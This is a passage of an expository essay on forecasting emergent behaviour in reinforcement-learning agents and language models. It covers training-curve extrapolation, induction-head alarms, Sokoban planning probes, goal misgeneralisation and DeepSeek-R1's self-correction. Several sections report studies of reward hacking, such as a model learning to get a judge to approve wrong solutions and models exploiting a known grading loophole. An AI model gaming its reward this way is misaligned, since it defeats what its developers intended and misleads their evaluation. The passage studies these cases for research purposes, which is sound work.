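The mouse's regret is also a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create its steps. The researchers used a cut-off to decide when a policy had changed, but they found that moving it within a reasonable range made little difference to the dates. In the language-model study, Baherwani and colleagues used an all-or-nothing test, counting a skill as present once the correct token became the model's first choice. However, they also tracked that token's probability, which rose sharply too.

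The objection applies more strongly to the depth experiments. Wang and colleagues counted the steps an agent spent near its goal, so a humanoid that got halfway to the goal scored the same as one that never moved. Their recordings of falling, walking and vaulting show that the behaviour did change, but measuring how far the humanoid got might have shown more gradual progress.

The objection also applies to SGCRL's first successes in the bin task. A graph of successes would have stayed flat for thousands of episodes while the agent was learning to push the block and pick it up.

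In reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing scoring can also delay learning itself when the score is the agent's reward. An agent rewarded only for complete success gets no credit for partial progress, so it may take much longer to learn. By contrast, when researchers change how they grade a language model's answers after training, they don't change what the model learned.

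## Can emergence be forecast without knowing its cause?

Premise 3 holds that a reliable forecast for a new setting requires knowing the cause. One objection is that people often forecast from observed patterns alone. For example, people can use Elliott and colleagues' formula for the mouse without singular learning theory, although the formula was fitted only to completed runs. Other researchers have tried to forecast scores, skills and cheating before they appeared.

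### Extending a training curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They then fitted the curve

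R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the amount of computing used so far, in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the point where the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.30, the ceiling is 0.65, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The formula then gives a pass rate of 0.475 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.62 after 50,000 and 0.63 after 100,000.

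In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. Three shorter runs suggested an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling. The match is close, but as the invented numbers show, a curve can be almost flat by that stage, and a forecast of no change would then be nearly as accurate. Khatri and colleagues also got good results extending curves from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours.

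The formula doesn't include what the model is learning or why, so anyone with data from half a run can use it. But those data don't determine which curve to fit. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for the earlier stage of language-model training, to the same half of the run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model solves every problem. They preferred the S-shaped curve largely because its forecasts were more accurate and stable.

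The method also works only if training stays stable. Some of the training methods compared got worse with more computing. The formula cannot represent this decline because its curve only rises towards a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts from such curves were highly reliable in maths up to twice the computing used for the fit, but varied more in coding and planning.

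### When the score is right and the behaviour is a surprise

Very different behaviours can produce the same score. Khatri and colleagues saw a mild version of this in runs with small batches, where the pass rate kept improving on problems like those used in training while results on other benchmarks stalled.

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a language model that learned to answer medical questions using a search tool, with rewards from an automatic checker. The reward levelled off at about step 50. The answers became much shorter at about step 60, the model began to avoid searching at about step 110, and it started mixing in other languages at about step 140. Someone who extended the reward curve from step 50 could have predicted the later reward correctly and still missed all of these changes.

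Some changes in behaviour are reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when a second model judged its solutions favourably. Late in training, the first model's accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the judge approve wrong solutions.

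Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable agents could shift abruptly to behaviour that raised the proxy reward, the score used in training, but lowered the true reward, which measures what the designers want. Someone who had seen only the weaker agents would have had no examples of this behaviour. If they had extrapolated from the proxy reward, they would have expected the stronger agents to be better.

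### Forecasting when a skill will appear

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a particular skill would appear in each training run. The paper is a single-author preprint, and none of its experiments involve reinforcement learning.

In the main experiments, small transformers learned to predict the next token in an artificial language. The skill was induction, continuing a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. Baherwani and colleagues' counting task for the Pythia models required much the same skill. Howe counted induction as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by 2 nats (roughly 7.4 times the probability on the correct token) at two checks in a row.

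Thirty models that differed only in their seeds learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's forecasting rule used an earlier sign, the formation of a *previous-token head*. This is an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one. When a score for this pattern reached 0.10, the rule raised an alarm and predicted that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps later.

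The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the models learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning time was 975 steps, about 15% of the time the skill took to appear. Howe's forecast interval was 300 steps wide, while an interval that ignored the alarm and covered the full range of earlier results would have been about 1,750 steps wide.

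Howe first checked the intervals on half of the original models, then ran three blind tests. For each test, Howe finalised the rule and recorded it in a public repository before training new models, then scored the forecasts once.

| Test | What changed | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out models | Only the seed | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 |
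| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, since an alarm that goes off in every run would never miss an event. Some were trained on a language without any repetition, and others had only one layer, which is too few for this mechanism. The main result uses 18 of these runs, and the alarm went off in none of them.

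### The alarm needed an explanation too

Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even if nothing repeats. In this language, the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, but induction never followed. The models had developed the previous-token head for a different reason.

Howe solved this by raising an alarm only if repetition was also starting to help the model at the same check. This combined rule gave no false alarms in the paper's 33 blocked runs, and its median warning in the new language was 1,900 steps.

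Howe used knowledge of how induction works both to choose the signal and to repair the rule, so the paper does not show, despite its title, that one can forecast a skill without knowing its cause. There is also evidence that the previous-token head helps cause induction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research into how neural networks work internally, describes an experiment that built this head's contribution directly into one-layer models. The models learned to use earlier context in a way that they otherwise never did.

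Signals that did not depend on the mechanism were less useful. A threshold on the training loss, the model's average prediction error, ranked the 30 models equally well. But it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the skill as it appeared. The models' slight early improvement at copying was unrelated to when induction appeared.

Howe found a similar problem in 466 runs of small networks that showed *grokking*, where a network fits its training data early but handles new data well only much later. In ordinary runs, the overall size of the network's weights gave useful warning of the improvement, but when an intervention held that size fixed, the median warning fell to zero. A more elaborate forecaster also failed under the intervention, though its median warning in ordinary runs was 10,400 steps. A rule that included limits drawn from earlier work on the mechanism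 still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the intervention.

Even the successful induction forecast depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the wait between alarm and skill 2.27 times as long, so the prediction of 825 to 1,125 steps would have failed. Howe noticed that the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way to the skill's appearance, and instead predicted that the skill would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. Howe does not know why the proportion is so steady.

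The new rule covers more settings but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts that induction will appear between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. In the original experiment, that interval is almost as wide as the full range of results, so the alarm adds little to what past runs already show. The rule is more useful when a change in training speeds up or slows down the whole process.

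Howe ran all the replications in the paper. They include seven sets of publicly available models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, in which the previous-token head again formed before induction. This supports the order of events but not the timing forecasts, because there is only one public run per configuration.

### Forecasting reward hacking

Barez and colleagues also mention a statistical model that predicts reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. This means that, given a random case that turns into hacking and a random case that doesn't, the model has an 82% chance of giving the first a higher risk score. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

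The result comes from *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), a study of language models about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The models' reward came from a network that estimates how much people would like a response. Abahana compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if this learned reward rose while a separate AI judge's score fell. The predictor used only measurements taken before each change, such as the earlier scores and response length.

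A predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 can still raise mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. Abahana's figures imply that about 38 of the 576 changes in the test set were hacking. The predictor caught about 30 of them but raised about 150 false alarms.

The same prompts and training runs could appear in both the predictor's training and test data. As Abahana acknowledges, the result therefore does not show that the predictor would work on new prompts or runs. Some of its success may also come from chance variation in the scores. If a response gets an unusually high score from the judge by chance, the next response to that prompt will probably score lower, even if the model has not changed. A predictor given the earlier score can predict this drop without detecting hacking.

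Barez and colleagues write that nearly all evidence for early-warning signals inside networks is retrospective. Researchers usually find a signal after training has finished, then look back to see when it first appeared.

A model's current hacking rate can also be a poor guide to its rate soon afterwards. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a test that scores how far a model has internalised a flawed reward. Some checkpoints had high scores but hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts, and twenty steps later their hacking rate reached 37%. Others had low scores but already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts, and their later rate was 25%.

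*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against premise 3, because it forecasts reward hacking before a reinforcement learning run begins. Its language models learned to solve programming exercises whose grading had a known loophole. It forecasts the *onset* of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts used the loophole.

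Their simulator, SimHack, does not represent the network's weights. For each exercise, it stores the probability that an attempt will be correct, hacking or something else. It then repeats two steps:

1. Draw a batch of imaginary attempts from these probabilities.
2. Adjust the probabilities for all the exercises, using patterns learned from earlier training runs.

Chance matters because a model has to stumble on the loophole before training can reinforce it. If 1% of attempts at an exercise are hacks, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has about a 47% chance. This may help explain why Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each exercise.

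The simulator SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to forecast runs of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight unseen training recipes (combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the order of exercises). Its predictions of the median onset of the emergent behaviour were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5% when compared with five other runs, which also shows how much the onset varies by chance.

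Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of exercises before training. In the real runs, the chosen orders delayed the onset by 96.6%. This is a more demanding test than explaining old data, because the researchers acted on the forecast and then checked the result.

SimHack challenges premise 3 less directly than it first appears to. Deng and colleagues did not need to know how the network changed internally, but they already knew the models would hack because the grading rewarded hacking. Although the hacking was unintended, it was not emergent in the sense of being unrewarded.

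### What past runs can supply

All of these forecasts were for a score or behaviour that somebody had named in advance. SimHack sorts attempts into three categories, so a new form of cheating that the detector did not recognise would be counted as "correct" or "other". Before the first hide-and-seek experiment, nobody could have fitted a curve to box riding, because nobody had thought of it. Once it had happened, predicting when it would appear in the next run would have been an ordinary statistical problem.

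Forecasters also need examples to learn from. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a network to read one of a language model's written chains of reasoning and predict how often the model would give the same answer again. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the general-purpose language models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though it gave no explanation. But its training examples came from running the model ten times on each question, and it needed further training to adapt to a new dataset. The network also predicted how a finished model would behave, not whether new behaviours would emerge.

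Barez and colleagues describe how fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular task, can make a skill emerge in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring this effect in small models, researchers could predict whether the skill would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing. Howe's method needs many runs with different seeds, as well as runs in which the skill cannot develop, but developers of the largest models usually have only one run and no comparison runs in which the skill was blocked.

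Finally, the patterns learned from past runs have to hold in future ones. The training method can change if the forecaster has learned how the change affects the result, as SimHack did for learning rates and the order of exercises. But all of SimHack's forecasts were for runs that used the same pool of exercises as the earlier ones, so they are not evidence about a different environment with different loopholes.

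Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A forecaster who knows which behaviour to look for, and has enough past runs and a familiar environment, can make useful predictions while knowing little about the cause. This can work even in new settings, provided they differ from the old ones in ways the past runs help to predict.

When a new setting differs from past runs in ways they do not cover, forecasters cannot tell from past records which differences matter. The previous-token head and the size of the weights both seemed reliable signals of the skill until Howe changed the conditions that had linked them to it. A better version of the premise is that forecasts become unreliable under such changes unless the forecaster knows enough about the cause to judge whether the changes affect it.

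Emergence can be forecast without a full explanation of its cause, since Howe's rule worked without any explanation of why the alarm came 84% of the way to the skill. But a behaviour nobody has thought of, such as a robot arm punching the lid of a box, is hard to forecast even with a good explanation.

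## What does looking inside a trained agent add?

Bastankhah and colleagues' theorems describe how SGCRL's learning rule moves its vectors, so they apply even to runs that haven't started. They give a mechanistic account of the *learning algorithm*, which explains what training will tend to produce. A mechanistic account of the *trained network* explains how one particular network turns observations into actions, and researchers can work it out only after training.

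As Barez and colleagues point out, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Someone who understood gradient ascent perfectly still couldn't tell from that alone whether an agent that solves puzzles had memorised tricks or learned to plan. Examining the network might show that the agent had learned to plan, but it would not explain why training had produced that ability.

### A puzzle-solving agent with no built-in planner

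Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step.

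Some agents plan because their designers gave them a model of the environment and a procedure for searching through possible moves, but this agent had neither. Its network, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three layers of memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks. In each tick, every layer updates each square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares. After training for 250 million steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

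Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. This looks like planning, but rules of thumb might also work better with more computation. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated their consequences, and acted on the result.

### Reading the plan from the agent's memory

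Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

Bush and colleagues looked for these answers with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained separately from the agent. Each probe took the 32 numbers for one square, calculated a weighted sum for each answer, and picked the answer with the highest sum. A probe with only 160 weights can hardly solve Sokoban itself, so a high score suggests that the agent's memory already contained the answer. For comparison, they also trained probes on the picture of the board.

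"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The table therefore gives F1 scores for the four directions instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
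| How the agent will step onto the square | 0.72–0.80 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| How a box will leave the square | 0.80–0.90 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.81–0.88 | 0–0.31 |

For example, when the layer 2 probe predicted that the agent would push a box up from a square, it was right 91% of the time, and it found 92% of the squares where this happened.

The comparison in the last column is easy to beat because a single square of the board contains no information about the walls around it. When the probes could use a patch of 3 by 3 squares, those trained on the agent's memory scored at least 0.92 for box movements, compared with about 0.4 for those trained on the board.

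The same method can also provide evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's moves one to ten steps ahead. The probes predicted these moves only slightly better from the agent's memory than from the board. So the agent's plan appears to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

The researchers decoded the arrows after every tick to watch plans develop. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down into a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the problem. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, its decoded plans predicted its later actions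 more accurately.

### Changing the plan

A network can contain information it never uses, so probes alone cannot show that the plan guides the agent. Bush and colleagues tested whether it does by editing the agent's memory. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short option.

The researchers took the weights that the probe used to recognise "never" and added them to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that followed it. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from untrained probes.

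| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied greatly between untrained probes. Their average of about 30% in most tests suggests that disturbing the agent's memory of the short route is sometimes enough to send it the other way. But the trained probes did much better, so the content of the edit mattered too.

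Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, one box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box was at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target would earn a point but seal the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it moved at once, but most of them when it had extra time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues got it to solve levels without the extra time by adding a suitable arrow to its memory. Changing a representation changed where the agent went, as it did with the edited floor patch in the SGCRL experiments.

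These results suggest that someone reading the arrows could predict where the agent would push a box before the box moved, even in a level that neither the person nor the agent had seen. Bush and colleagues also show the agent planning sensibly with extra boxes, or when walls appeared partway through a level, but they give these only as examples and don't report a success rate.

### Could anyone have foreseen the planner?

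Predicting what a planner will do is different from predicting that training will produce one. Bush and colleagues chose this agent because its behaviour already looked like planning. The title of Guez and colleagues' 2019 paper, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, suggests that they had planning in mind too. Planning was emergent here in the sense that it was not rewarded, but it was probably not a complete surprise.

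To see when the plan appeared, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many more levels the copy could solve with five steps of thinking time than without it. The probes' performance and the number of extra levels solved rose together, fairly early in training.

This is weaker evidence than the edits, because an agent that is getting better at Sokoban also behaves less erratically, which makes its future moves easier for any probe to predict. The two measures also rose over the same period, so the results do not show that the plan could have given early warning, as the previous-token head did in Howe's experiments.

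Bush and colleagues also did not establish how the network and the environment affect whether planning emerges, or whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. They found signs of planning in networks of the same design that had only one tick per move, and in a ResNet, a standard type of network without memory, so repeated ticks do not seem to be necessary. They also report preliminary evidence of planning from a version of Pac-Man. One way to test the environment's effect would be to train agents on a version of Sokoban where mistakes can be undone and see whether they still learn to plan.

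### Recovering the algorithm

Bush and colleagues showed that the agent has a plan and uses it. They also described how the plan grows, but not how the network's weights make it grow. Two months later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, traced much of this process to the weights. The main analysis was of a separately trained network of the same design.

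The agent's network has three layers of 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and could read many of them directly, without a probe. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classed 59 of the channels as *path channels*, which hold the planned movements of the boxes and the agent.

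They then erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step:

- Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%.
- Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%.
- Erasing the other 37 channels in the network cut it by 10.5%.

The researchers also controlled the agent better by editing channels than by using probes. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a different action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

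The weights between channels show how the plan grows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. If "box right" is active on a square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right. Other weights add turns, but these are weaker, so paths tend to continue straight.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another route develop.
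4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

To check the third step, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, because they recovered the main parts of the planning algorithm but not everything the network uses to solve levels. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Their simplified description leaves out one of the network's two memory stores, although averaging out its contents at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%.

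Even this partial account let the researchers predict behaviour that the reward would not suggest. They found no measure of path length in the network's path channels, although the agent loses a little reward with each step. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to construct a case in which the agent took the longer of two paths.

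The researchers also predicted how to extend the agent's abilities. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its plans faded on longer paths. Making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40 by 40 level. This was a single level, and they had to replace the part of the network that chooses moves, because the original works only on small boards.

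Four more networks, trained with different seeds, had the same kind of path-extending weights and the same competition between directions. The planning method stayed much the same across seeds, whereas SGCRL's seeds had produced some agents that flicked the block and others that lifted it. Someone who had examined the inside of the first network could have made a good guess about the next four. But that guess would be a forecast from past runs, like those in the previous section, and would not explain why training keeps producing this method.

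### Foraging agents and a memory that training supplied

Unlike in Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board, an agent in *ForageWorld* sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares in an arena of 96 by 96. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied these agents as a biologist might study animals, by combining records of their movements with measurements of their networks.

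In a new arena, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned to places where they had found food. They favoured returning to patches where they had eaten less and seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. These preferences were inferred from a statistical model fitted to choices the agents had already made.

Behaviour also changed abruptly during training. Early on, agents stayed near the starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 updates, they began to travel much further and make tools far more often. The reward curves showed only part of this change. The researchers described it afterwards and did not try to predict when it would happen.

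Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the network contained information about the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. They interpret this as evidence of memory and planning that emerged without a built-in model of the world. The evidence for planning is much weaker than in Sokoban. An agent already walking towards a lake has a fairly predictable future position, whether or not it has compared the lake with other destinations. The researchers did not edit the network's memory to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

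The agents' memory for position came from a training objective that the designers had added, which required the agents to predict their own position relative to the start. When the researchers removed this objective, they could no longer decode position better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The looping search, however, may well have emerged without anyone asking for it.

### Good scores and the wrong goal

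An agent can also learn a goal that its designers did not intend, even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Training scores could not have revealed the problem, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

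More varied training helped, though how much variety an agent needs apparently depends on the task. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the goal had always been near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to place the goal across a much wider area before agents stopped heading for the corner.

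Looking inside the CoinRun agent gave a mixed result. Its critic scored states near the end of the level highly, and a visible coin made no clear difference to the score. This correctly suggested that the agent was not pursuing coins. The scores were highest just before the wall at the end, which also suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall passable. The agent should have stopped there if its policy followed the critic, but it carried on through the wall in all 114 cases.

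In SGCRL, the critic's representations helped to predict where the agent would go. In CoinRun, a forecast based on the critic would have been right about the coin but wrong about the wall. The researchers compared scenes with and without a coin and found that the critic was insensitive to it. Anyone who had thought to make that comparison could instead have moved the coin and watched the agent. An internal test is more useful when the situation is too dangerous or expensive to stage.

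Unlike the box ride in hide-and-seek, people had anticipated goal misgeneralisation. One of the mazes came from a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger. Another environment, in which agents collected more keys than they needed to open the rewarded chests, came from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. Both proposals relied on reasoning about training and the task, before there was a trained network to inspect.

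Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions that make this failure possible. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal must coincide with the intended one in training but differ from it later. An engineer can check for both conditions in advance, but they do not determine which goal the agent will learn. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, and the researchers could not have predicted from the two conditions that it would follow colour over shape.

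## Does the argument hold for language-model agents?

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights, so nearly everything they could do came from that training. A language-model agent can already do a great deal before reinforcement learning starts, because its developers first train it to predict text, which is called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then improves it at tasks such as solving maths problems or, when it has access to tools, writing and running code. The pretraining text includes worked solutions, people correcting their own mistakes, and descriptions of cheating.

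For a language model, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The pretrained model is therefore already a policy, and it gives a small probability to a huge number of behaviours. In the robot-arm tasks, a random policy failed 600,000 times in a row. Suppose a pretrained model does something useful once in 1,000 attempts, and each training step samples 512 attempts. Each step then has a 40% chance of containing an example to reinforce, and the chance of getting at least one in ten steps is over 99%.

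Experts' past failures to foresee emergent behaviour may be a poor guide to language-model agents, because developers can study a working model before reinforcement learning begins. Studying it helps more if training mostly makes existing behaviours more common than if it produces new ones.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known dispute about this concerns *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek. Its researchers suspected that human examples of good reasoning might limit what a model could discover, so they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on such examples. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

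The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for following a set format, but not for reasoning in any particular way. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drew 16 answers to each question and gave each one an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

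Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also became longer, and the model more often checked its work and tried other approaches. In one solution it stopped partway, wrote "wait" and "aha moment", and went back over the problem. The researchers reported a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" and saw it as evidence that a model can develop reasoning strategies by itself, given the right incentives.

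A change of settings may help explain why the increase was sudden. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and they credit this with a jump in both accuracy and length. According to the paper's supplement, the use of "wait" spiked after step 8,000. The researchers do not connect the spike to the new limit, and the timing alone cannot show that one caused the other. But longer answers leave more room for reconsidering, so someone who knew about the planned change might have predicted a jump at about that time.

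### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that introduced SGCRL) checked whether R1-Zero's self-correction was new. They gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. It already corrected itself fairly often, using words such as "aha" and "wait", and so did nearly all the other *base models* (models that have had only pretraining) they tested. R1-Zero corrected itself more often than its base model, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

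Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that the learning rule itself, GRPO, may contribute to the growing length. GRPO divides an answer's effect on training by its number of tokens, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 1/1,000 in an answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 1/10,000 in an answer of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers used a corrected version of the algorithm, wrong answers did not keep getting longer. They trained much smaller models than DeepSeek's, so it is unclear how much this effect contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers.

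Self-correction also doesn't depend on human-sounding exclamations. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication in which the model learned complex self-correction without them.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many openly available models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on a standard maths test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on", did not take its place.

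| Starting model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | under 0.01 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B (the one exception) | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after extra training on 512 solutions containing "Wait" | 7.52 | 0 |

OLMo-3's developers released copies of the model from each stage of its training. The word was almost absent after the main pretraining stage and common after a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning.

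The starting model is therefore a good guide to whether "wait" will appear, but what reinforcement learning does to the word also depends on the training method, so a forecaster needs to know about both. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, "wait" became slightly rarer instead of more than twice as common. In the last row of the table, the word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

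Kou and colleagues point out that a model can reflect without writing "wait". To find out what the word signals, they gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error they had inserted. Before reinforcement learning, the model soon wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the faulty solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, it did so after 73.7% and 25.4%. Training made this existing habit better at catching errors but also caused more false alarms.

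Using another AI model to identify reflection can also be unreliable. In a sample of 60 sentences, revisions became rarer during training according to one AI judge, but more common according to human experts.

### New abilities or better odds?

A model could inherit its habit of self-correction and still learn to solve problems it previously could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

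The number of attempts allowed can change which model looks better. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, then after reinforcement learning solve A in 90% of attempts but never solve B. The trained model does better on average with one attempt per problem, but with 500 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

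| Attempts per problem | Base model: average pass rate | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at maths, programming and problems involving images, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the pass rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the pass rate for 256 attempts fell.

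Lucky guesses could favour the base models, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the successful answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions in an easier maths benchmark. Results were similar on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing.

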